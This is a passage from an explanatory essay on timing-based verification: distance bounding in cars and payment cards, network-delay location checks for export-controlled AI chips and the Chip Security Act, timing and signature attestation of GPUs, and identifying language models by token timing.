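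The same analysis concluded that three protocols do not resist terrorist fraud, although their designers claimed they did. For two of them, this conclusion depends on a strict formal definition, which *Subtle kinks in distance-bounding* concedes may be too strong. The attack on the third was "almost trivial". Resistance is hard to judge partly because researchers disagree about what it means for an accomplice to gain no lasting advantage. Avoine and colleagues describe several formal definitions, some of which nobody has managed to compare with one another.

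Protocols with security proofs against all three frauds exist, but they need more rounds. Boureanu and Vaudenay designed one, DB1, and calculated how many rounds it needs when noise corrupts 5% of them and the verifier wants to accept fewer than 1 in 1,000 cheats and reject fewer than 1 in 100 honest provers. If challenges and replies can each take three values, 14 rounds are enough against distance fraud or mafia fraud, but resisting terrorist fraud takes 54. An earlier protocol with a comparable proof needed 181.

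Sealed hardware is another defense against terrorist fraud. If provers can neither inspect nor alter their own devices, they have no registers to hand over, and Avoine and colleagues treat terrorist fraud in that case as equivalent to mafia fraud. This is probably the better approach for an ankle bracelet, though the guarantee then depends on how well the casing keeps the wearer out.

The same problem arises when a person passes off an AI's answers as their own, because a willing helper has the ability the verifier is looking for and the person does not. Distance bounding isn't designed to detect a helper close at hand. Avoine and colleagues give the example of an enemy aircraft that passes for a friendly one because a real friendly aircraft is inside the detection zone. An AI helper may be running on the person's own laptop, which leaves no extra travel time to measure. The usual defence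 doesn't work here either, because a model that answers a question about a page of text reveals no secret worth protecting.

### Distance bounding in cars, phones and payment cards

Commercial products have begun to include distance bounding. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists an ultra-wideband transceiver, a contactless card chip and a Bluetooth chip from the manufacturer NXP, as well as the EMV standard for contactless payments.

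The technology is furthest along in digital keys, where a phone or watch opens a door or a car. *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (Anliker, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) explains why ultra-wideband suits this purpose. Its symbols, the smallest units of the signal, last only nanoseconds, so an attacker who recognises one early gains very little time. With cautious settings, an attacker who can't predict the symbols can't feasibly make the signal seem to arrive sooner.

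Distance bounding is harder to secure over Bluetooth. Its new ranging method, Channel Sounding, measures round-trip time in a band about 2 megahertz wide, compared with roughly 500 for ultra-wideband, and a narrower band means longer symbols. In simulations, Anliker and colleagues reshaped the signal to shorten the measured distance by up to 18 metres, which could be enough to make a phone in the kitchen appear to be next to a car in the drive. The manipulation was difficult to detect with the security checks in the Bluetooth specification.

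Distance bounding relies on the speed of light, but flaws in the surrounding software can still make it insecure. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) includes a security assessment of a car with an ultra-wideband key, which found a weakness in how the car handled failed distance readings. According to *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026), attacks on Wi-Fi's secure ranging mode become much more practical if permissive settings make the signal predictable.

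Payment cards may not yet use distance bounding, even if the EMV standard includes it. Mastercard's specification has a relay-resistance protocol, in which the card and the terminal exchange nonces and timing data and the card signs them. Visa has proposed its own protection. But Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SoK*, a review of attacks on contactless payments, that to their knowledge neither was yet available in cards or terminals.

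Hofmeier and colleagues add that earlier research had shown these protections to be ineffective. In that research, *Practical EMV Relay Protection* (2022), Radu, Chothia and colleagues report a way around Visa's proposal. They criticize Mastercard's less severely, saying that the time limits would be more reliable at a lower layer of the protocol, closer to the radio. Hancke and Kuhn had explained why in 2005: by the time a message reaches the payment software, error correction and retransmission have made its arrival time imprecise.

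Radu, Chothia and colleagues designed a replacement, L1RP, that does its timing at the lower layer. Mastercard and EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the EMV standard, have accepted L1RP, according to *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, a page on the website of Ioana Boureanu, one of the designers. Boureanu also led a project to amend ISO 14443, the contactless standard. *ISO/IEC Standardisation work* reports that the standard now includes part of the relay protection.

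Whether shops will enforce tight time limits depends partly on commercial incentives. Hofmeier and colleagues note that a payment company may do better by accepting some fraudulent payments than by rejecting honest ones, because rejected customers take their business elsewhere. A terminal with a strict τ would stop more relays but also refuse more people holding their own card against the reader.

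## Can network delay show where an AI chip is?

A payment terminal communicates with a card directly, over a few centimetres of air. An AI chip in a data centre may be an ocean away from whoever wants to check on it, and their messages travel over the internet, where indirect routes and queues add delay. Nobody can use network delay to place a chip to within a few metres under these conditions. But the people who most want to know where a chip is need much less precision, because they are asking whether it is still in the country that bought it.

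The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers get round the rules through shell companies in third countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. GPS can't reliably show where a chip is, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are too easy to fake.

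### From a delay to a place

The alternative is to time the chip's replies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan that builds on a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne, works roughly like this:

1. An operator rents landmark servers, which are computers at known places that will do the timing. They should stand closest together near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another. Since they know their own positions, they learn how delay relates to distance in their part of the internet.
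3. The chip's owner opens the firewall to the landmarks, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. On Nvidia's chips this key sits on the die, the piece of silicon itself.
4. A landmark sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs it, and the landmark records the round-trip time. It measures about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, since traffic on the network can only add delay.
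5. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance, which draws a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
6. The operator repeats all this over hours or days and raises an alarm only if the readings stay suspicious.

Most AI chips can't manage a network connection themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same machine carries the messages. That processor must not hold a copy of the key, or it could answer without the chip.

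Light in fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. Any time the chip spends signing its reply adds to the measured round trip and so increases this maximum distance.

A landmark in the right city can locate a chip much more precisely than to within a thousand kilometres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who says that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. If a chip sold to a firm in Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the method is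 more than precise enough to tell the two cities apart.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors a bill on the subject, has described a far tighter check, which uses a module near the chip and a limit of 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 kilometres in that time, so for a signal to get there and back, the chip must be within 1.5 kilometres, or about a mile, of the module. This locates the chip only if the module's own location is known. Ten microseconds also leaves very little time for network equipment or cryptography.

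### Detours and private lines

Real cables don't run straight, and every router adds a little delay, so the speed-of-light circle is usually much too large. The operator can draw a smaller circle using the delays that the landmarks measure between one another. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends plotting distance against delay for each pair of landmarks, drawing a curve that about 95% of the pairs fall below, and reading the chip's maximum distance off that curve. The chip could still be outside the smaller circle, because about one pair in twenty was further apart than the curve allows.

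According to the plan, researchers have reached a median error under 100 kilometres, in one result with 80 landmarks in Europe and in another with 450 in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports mandatory checks, gives a similar median accuracy of about 60 miles and calls that enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more cautious assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which puts the best case at about 20 miles.

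Half of all errors are larger than the median, and the median doesn't show how large the worst ones are. This hardly matters for telling Malaysia from China, but Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so an error of 100 kilometres could place a chip that is really in Seoul in the wrong country.

Indirect routes cause a different kind of mistake. Some internet providers send even domestic traffic through another country, which makes a chip look far away even if its owner reported its location truthfully. Keeping the shortest of 20 times doesn't help if all 20 messages took the same detour. The verifier can instead choose landmarks with direct connections to the owner's provider, trace the path the messages took, or phone the provider to ask about the route.

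Smugglers can also add delay deliberately. *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that this only widens the area in which the chip might be, and AI Frontiers adds that a chip that could be anywhere on Earth would arouse suspicion. This holds if honest owners' chips rarely respond slowly and someone investigates slow responses.

Fast answers are more worrying than slow ones because they can make a chip seem nearer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a well-equipped adversary could do this with unusually direct private connections. A signal on such a line can travel faster than the calibrated curve predicts but not faster than the physical limit, so the line would not help a chip in Shenzhen that has to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds. This is a strong argument for placing many landmarks near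 the likely smuggling routes, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, and then setting strict time thresholds.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Little evidence shows that this works on AI chips specifically. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips with landmarks hosted on Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that an operator needn't build its own landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Alpay and Alpay's experiment, which located a rented graphics processor in Sofia, tested the same principle on very few machines.

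Nvidia has gone further in practice, after years of opposing tighter controls. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free and initially optional tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool combines reports from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export rules within the US Commerce Department, uses its records in audits.

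Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, no list of the chips it covers and no explanation of what happens to a company that declines. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100s used in the demonstration. The figure of 100,000 is the number of chips enrolled and doesn't measure how often the software locates a chip correctly.

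### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a check of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original text would have required a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The new version extends the deadline to a year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

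The rewriting also changed what the bill requires. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. Timing replies from landmark servers is one permitted mechanism, but the Act could take full effect without it, because Commerce could instead choose periodic on-site audits or periodic statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also choose different mechanisms for different regions.

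A smaller change matters for enforcement, because the check would catch very little if companies didn't report failures. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to write a rule making companies report chips that fail the check. Huizenga's June text says only that the rule "may include" this requirement.

The bill now depends on the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the bill was not law. At a hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are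 getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

### If the key leaves the chip

However accurate the timing, network delay only limits where the key can be. Someone who extracted the key could leave a decoy device holding it in Kuala Lumpur to answer the landmarks while the chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Confidential Compute, the Nvidia security system these keys belong to, was not built to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access, which a smuggler has.

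James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and hard to remove. Doing so takes highly specialised tools. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler with a shipment of 10,000 would have to succeed 10,000 times. This seems to me the better half of the reply, 

because it turns one feat of laboratory skill into a production line.

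Tee and Happel identify a chip by its small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as the chip's fingerprint. Each challenge includes a random number that changes the race, so an old answer can't be reused. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

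But the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, while the method relies on differences of milliseconds. An adversary who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise the problem in general terms and call for adversarial testing. They have also not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and heat up.

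### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't reply to a location check while it is packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't locate chips between export and installation, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A diverted chip would still have to leave location checks unanswered for the rest of its working life, but a missing reply is informative only if someone expected one. That requires a register of where each chip should be. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to keep a register but doesn't require it, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory.

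Some honest owners also keep their chips offline, in data centres cut off from the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to on-site audits for these chips. But Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking serial numbers. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and a company that knows the date can prepare.

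### Cost, and trust abroad

Cost is the weakest objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 each. These estimates exclude the work that owners do on their networks and investigators do on false alarms, but they are tiny compared with the value of the chips.

Winning foreign buyers' trust is harder. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and critics of the bill fear that foreign customers will turn to Huawei if American chips report to American servers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the timing scheme would not reveal the customer's data or the chip's exact location. Huizenga's text of the bill does not forbid kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely, although supporters say the bill rules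 them out. It states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require one. *Location Verification for AI Chips* also suggests that chips might one day slow down or shut off after failed checks, so foreign buyers have reason to worry about remote shutdown.

The buyer may benefit, though, because Huizenga's text asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. A country that now struggles to get chips might prefer a tracked chip to none.

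In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise, and describes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Fleet Intelligence has since made it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, but "untested" is still partly fair. The published accuracy figures come from ordinary servers in Europe and the United States, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries needs testing. A trial in Malaysia, with known chips in known places and some people trying to cheat, would be more informative than further argument about feasibility.

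### A chip, not a customer

When a check succeeds, the verifier learns that something holding a particular chip's key was within a certain radius of a landmark at a certain time. The signature covers only the challenge, not the program the chip is running, so the chip could be running any model or none. Verifying the software requires a different kind of attestation.

The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents computing time on chips in Kuala Lumpur, the chips stay where they should be and their replies arrive on time. Congress is addressing remote access separately, through provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the package.

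The repair shop from earlier would gain even less, because the dealer's agent might send its offer from a server whose chips have passed every location check while the model that wrote the offer runs in another building or country.

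## Can timing show that a machine runs the software it claims to run?

A chip can prove its identity with a built-in key even if someone has replaced its software. If a verifier asks the program to identify itself, an altered version can return the same answer as the original. The verifier needs attestation, which is evidence from a machine about which hardware it is or which software it runs. Software-based attestation gets this evidence by timing a calculation. It needs no secret key or special hardware, so it suits old computers and cheap devices without them.

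### Reading memory in a random order

Suppose an electricity company has a copy of the maker's software for a meter and wants to know whether the meter still runs it. The company sends the meter a random seed as a challenge, and the meter returns a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of its memory that almost certainly changes if any byte does. The seed fixes the order in which the meter reads its memory, and the checksum depends on that order, so an altered meter can't just return a correct checksum stored in advance. The company does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the results.

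An altered meter can still produce the right checksum if it stores the original bytes and substitutes them whenever a read lands on altered ones. But because the reads are unpredictable, it has to check every one. If a read normally takes 20 clock cycles and the check adds 2, the checksum takes 10% longer. The company accepts only a correct checksum that arrives within τ.

SWATT, a 2004 design for small embedded devices, works this way and covers the device's entire memory. Random reads often repeat, so covering everything takes many more reads than there are memory locations. With N locations and k reads, the chance of missing a particular location is

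(1 − 1/N)ᵏ ≈ e^(−k/N)

Ten reads per location reduce this to about 1 in 22,000. That many reads take little time on a device with a few thousand bytes of memory, but *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) points out that the running time becomes prohibitive on a machine with a large memory.

### Pioneer: half a millisecond on a PC

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) describes a system for ordinary PCs that checks much less memory. Its checksum covers only a small checking program. Once this program passes the check, it computes a hash of the software to be verified, sends the hash to the verifier and starts the software. The processor ignores ordinary interruptions throughout, so that nothing else can take over in between.

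PC processors carry out several instructions at once, so an extra instruction may add no time if it fills an idle slot. Seshadri and colleagues tried to leave no idle slots. Their code uses all sixteen of the processor's general-purpose registers, and each step needs the result of the one before. The fastest forgery they considered computes the checksum over a clean copy kept elsewhere in memory, which adds 0.6 clock cycles per loop.

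Nobody could detect a delay of 0.6 cycles over a network, but the delay grows with the number of loops. The time an attacker might save in other ways, for instance through an unusually fast connection, stays the same. The number of loops n therefore has to satisfy

n > c · a / o

where c is the processor's clock speed, a is the most time an attacker could save in other ways, and o is the cost of the forgery in cycles per loop. For a 2.8 GHz processor and a saving of 0.25 milliseconds, n comes to about 1.2 million. Seshadri and colleagues used 2.5 million. An honest run took about 49 milliseconds, and the forgery added about half a millisecond.

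They tested this for two hours at each of two places on a local network. Every forged answer arrived late. At one place, 5 of 60 honest answers also arrived late, which a better estimate of the network delay could have prevented. They also used Pioneer to protect a program that looks for rootkits, malicious software that hides inside an operating system. The program found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they used.

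These results depend on strong assumptions. The verifier must know the exact processor, its clock speed and its memory delay, and the processor must not run faster than its rated speed. The checksum code must also be the fastest possible, because an attacker who wrote a faster version could use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues had no proof that their code was the fastest, and they had some evidence against it, because at certain points they could insert instructions that do nothing without slowing the code down. The machine must also have no outside help. They suggest connecting it to the verifier by a cable, which works but requires the verifier to be near the machine.

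### SAGE: the same idea on a graphics processor

Ivanov and colleagues applied the method to Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. The checksum code has to occupy all 108 of the chip's multiprocessors, because a cheat could use any that were idle. Nvidia publishes little about the chip's native instructions, so the researchers decoded the format and wrote the critical code by hand. That code used 99% of the chip's peak capacity.

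SAGE's verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same computer as the graphics processor, about 500 nanoseconds away from it. An enclave is a protected area of the main processor that even the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An outside party checks the enclave through Intel's attestation. SAGE therefore needs no secret in the graphics processor, but it still depends on the security of the main processor.

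Honest runs took 494.1 milliseconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit, τ, at 496.4 milliseconds. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the 428-instruction loop, which raised the average to 497.7 milliseconds. The test caught every altered run, but the fastest, at 496.6 milliseconds, exceeded the limit by only 0.2 milliseconds.

However, the version they timed lacked a defence that the full design needs. The checksum code has to rewrite part of itself as it runs, to stop a cheat from running altered code in one place while checking a clean copy in another. The A100 has no quick way to load the rewritten instructions. With this defence switched on, the code used only 75% of the chip's capacity, leaving the rest for a cheat to use. An added inner loop brought the figure back to 100%, but the verifier then needed 39 minutes on the Intel processor to compute the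 right answer. Ivanov and colleagues think Nvidia could solve this with a small change to the chip. Their experiment shows that timing can reveal one extra instruction on a graphics processor, but not yet that the complete system is secure.

### What a slightly faster machine does to the test

Researchers had already extended the method to larger networks before SAGE. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, tested 31 identical office PCs across ten network links, with six switches and three routers on the way. Their test forgery was still slow enough to stand out. In all three experiments, though, the gap was a tiny fraction of the running time:

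| Experiment | Machine | Honest run | Added by altered code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | 2.8 GHz PC | 49 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.1% |
| Kovah and colleagues | 31 office PCs | 111 ms | 1.9 ms | 1.7% |
| Ivanov and colleagues | A100 | 494 ms | 3.6 ms | 0.7% |

The percentage by which altered code slows the machine matters more than the absolute delay. If altered code takes 1% longer, a processor that is 1% faster than the verifier believes will make up the difference, however many loops the verifier asks for. The verifier therefore needs to know the hardware almost perfectly, and a threshold calibrated for one generation of chips is useless if the owner has secretly installed the next.

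A helper causes a related problem. If altered machine A passes its challenge to machine B, which is faster and runs the honest code, A can return B's answer as its own. The relay succeeds if B saves more time than the messages take to travel:

T · (1 − 1/f) > L

where T is the honest running time, f is how many times faster B is, and L is the round-trip time between the two machines. For SAGE's run of 494 milliseconds, a helper only 10% faster would save 45 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, it could be 4,500 kilometres away. Distance bounding avoids this by timing a reply that needs almost no computation, but here the computation is the evidence.

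Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the run until the time saved is too small to cover the network delay. But a shorter run also shrinks the time gap that reveals altered code, which is already only 3.6 milliseconds. For a helper inside the same computer, such as a second graphics processor, they suggest checking the fastest chip first and keeping it under control while checking the others.

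### The criticism of 2009

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues published the best-known attack on the whole approach in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009). They described two general ways for a device with malicious code on it to pass a check. One hides the code while the check runs, and the other compresses the legitimate software to make room for it. They also developed attacks specific to SWATT and another family of schemes, and carried out all of the attacks on ordinary wireless sensors. They argued that the schemes would be difficult to fix.

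Kovah and colleagues answered both general attacks. They dismissed the compression attack because its inventors had conceded that it changes the timing. To counter hidden code, they made the checksum depend on the addresses the program would return to after the check, so a cheat has to forge those too. An outside group they had asked to attack their system had independently found a simpler version of the hidden-code attack, which suggests that the weakness identified in the 2009 paper isn't limited to cheap sensors.

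The check covers only a tenth of a second, so an attacker who can put clean software in place for that long may restore the altered version afterwards. Kovah and colleagues rate this attack and the use of outside helpers as the more effective ones against their system, which they describe as offering "robust tamper-evidence, rather than tamper-proofing". That is a fair description for a company checking its own office PCs, where the hardware is known and few intruders will have a faster machine waiting. They did not think software timing alone would work over long-distance networks, because the check would have to run too long to outlast the variation in network delay.

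Research has continued on small devices. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, adapts remote software-based attestation to embedded systems that must meet real-time deadlines, such as those in factories and medical equipment. These systems are closer to SWATT's original setting than to an AI data centre, whose owner may have plenty of faster hardware.

### A signature in place of the stopwatch

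AI chip manufacturers have instead turned to confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the H100 was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive support for it. Attestation uses the same built-in key as the location checks, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.

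The chip signs the verifier's challenge together with hashes of its firmware and a record of its security settings. The verifier checks that Nvidia certified the signing key and compares the hashes with the values Nvidia publishes for approved firmware. The check doesn't depend on how quickly the chip replies, so the verifier can be on another continent and needn't know the chip's clock speed. A faster chip doesn't help a cheat forge the signature.

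Passing the check has no effect unless a person or program acts on the result. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a chip in confidential-computing mode does not become available for work automatically after attestation. The user or the management software has to look at the result and then mark the chip as ready.

A signature can be relayed just as a checksum can. If an altered computer forwards the challenge to an unaltered one, the verifier receives a genuine signature from the wrong machine. *Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) studied this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs. It proposes that someone at a public kiosk, such as a cash machine, use a smart card that requests signatures from the kiosk's TPM and measures how long they take. A late signature may mean that the TPM is somewhere else, so the timing tests whether the signing key is nearby,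 not whether the software is unaltered. In experiments, the method worked over practical ranges of the attacker's connection speed.

### What a hash of the weights can show

A customer who pays for a particular model wants to know that the chip is running that model, as well as which firmware it runs. A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The graphics processor's signed report covers neither. The usual solution is to add a second signed report from the main processor, which can attest to the software that started inside a protected virtual machine. That software can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the second report.

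The hash identifies the file exactly. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model, or a compressed version of the same one, the hash changes. When the weights are public, the customer can download them and calculate the correct hash. When they are secret, the customer has to trust the provider about which hash belongs to which model, but can still notice if the hash changes over time. No method based on response times gives such a definite answer about a model.

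Even so, the attestation report only shows that the weights were loaded. The customer can know that a given answer came from them only if the attested software ties the two together, for example by signing each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area. Someone also has to have read that software and confirmed that it does this, because a program with the expected hash could load the expensive model and then send every question to the cheap one.

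The TPM's report also describes the software only as it was when it started, and an attacker can compromise a program after it has loaded. Seshadri and colleagues raised this objection in 2005. They added that researchers had just found weaknesses in SHA-1, the hash function built into TPMs, and that existing machines could be fixed only by replacing the hardware. A timing-based check is easier to update.

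### When the prover owns the machine

Confidential computing was designed mainly for customers who rent someone else's computer and fear intruders or a curious administrator. Its protections are harder to maintain when the prover owns the data centre, can open the machines and has a strong reason to cheat, as a company hiding a forbidden training run from a government would.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points to repeated breaks of Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including the one SAGE relies on. For recent systems, it cites *TEE.fail*, a 2025 attack that taps the connection between a processor and its memory, as a practical and inexpensive break. Nvidia never promised protection against such physical attacks, but they make a valid signature weaker evidence when it comes from someone who has had physical access to the machine.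 An attacker who extracts a signing key can produce false reports with valid signatures.

### Filling the chip's memory

Monfared and colleagues therefore returned to timing with a more modest aim. They ask only whether a graphics processor is busy with a large job that its owner hasn't declared, not which software it is running. They assume that neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy.

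Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge. The first was a search for rare hashes, and the second was a long chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order. The third was a search built on multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which uses the parts of the chip that do most of the computation in AI. The verifier can check such a product without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying both sides by a few random vectors. A check with one vector misses a wrong product at most half the time, so a check with five, the number they used, misses it at most once in 32 attempts. In all three tests, running a language model on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. But these challenges have to run continuously, which uses a lot of power and slows down legitimate work.

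The fourth challenge fills memory instead. The verifier first sends 60 gigabytes of random data, which can't be compressed and which the chip has to keep in its own fast memory. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, the verifier asks for a hash that requires reading the data in a scattered order. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, every read crosses a much slower connection. On an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds.

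That gap is about a hundred times SAGE's, too large for ordinary variation in network delay to hide. The test also worked with real models. When Monfared and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large to share the chip with the test data, part of the data spilled into main memory and the answers came noticeably later. The owner could keep all the data on the chip, but the model would then run much more slowly.

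The gap is large because detecting a hidden large model is easier than detecting altered code. A cheat can disguise altered code with one extra instruction, but must find tens of gigabytes of fast memory to hide a large model. For the same reason, the result is less likely to become obsolete as programmers get better, though chips with more memory would need more data to fill them.

A second H100 could still hold the 60 gigabytes and answer in place of the first. Monfared and colleagues accept this because the rounding errors they use as a fingerprint identify only the type of chip, not the individual chip. A correct answer that arrives on time therefore shows that some H100 had most of its memory in use. This is still useful to an inspector, but only if the inspector knows how many chips the company owns.

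Monfared and colleagues have not yet set exact thresholds or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation. They describe their measurements as indicators, not proof. A small model could also run without pushing any of the test data out of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the test data leaves about 20 gigabytes free. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, needs about 14 gigabytes.

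## Can timing show which model is answering?

A customer could use a hash of the weights to identify the exact file a machine had loaded, but few customers can ask for one. Most send their questions to an internet address, called an endpoint, and get text back. The endpoint may belong to the company that made the model or to a gateway, a middleman that sells access to many companies' models through one account. Either could serve a different model from the one it promised, usually a cheaper one, which is known as model substitution. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. A customer who wants to check for substitution has only the text and its arrival times.

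### One token at a time

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on stopping AI services from leaking information through timing, describes two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens singly. A customer who receives the text as the model writes it can therefore measure the wait for the first token and then the inter-token time, the gap between one token and the next. For a reply of N tokens,

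total time = time to first token + sum of the N − 1 gaps

If the first token takes 0.4 seconds and 200 more follow at 20 milliseconds each, the reply takes 4.4 seconds.

A larger model does more calculation for each token, so the gaps between its tokens are usually longer, and a faster chip shortens them. A provider's server normally advances many customers' replies together in a batch, so one customer's gaps also depend partly on how much the others are requesting. Providers often use speculative decoding as well. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single step. When the guesses are right, several tokens come out at once, so a predictable sentence can have a different rhythm from a difficult one, even if the same model writes both on the same chip.

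### Sixteen small models and ten commercial ones

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tested whether these gaps identify a model. They began by running 16 open models on the same graphics card. The models came from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft and had 1 to 9 billion parameters each. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama to 9.9 milliseconds for the largest Gemma. When the models ran on the computer's main processor instead, the gaps were about ten times longer.

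Larger models were slower within a family, but size did not predict speed well across families. The gaps for an IBM model with 3 billion parameters averaged 7.2 milliseconds, slightly more than for a Llama model with 8 billion. Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, averaged 6.2 and 6.3 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so their averages alone could not separate them. Alhazbi and colleagues therefore also looked at how the gaps were distributed, since some models keep an almost constant pace and others are more irregular.

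Between two computers on a local network, the average gaps between packets rose by less than a millisecond. With the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average gaps were 57 to 176 milliseconds, and the models' distributions largely overlapped. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions, but delay can't be the whole explanation, because a delay that affects every packet equally leaves the gaps unchanged, and random variation mostly averages out. The averages grew 13- to 21-fold, which would make sense if each packet carried a dozen or more tokens. In that case, the client couldn't have measured most of the gaps between tokens.

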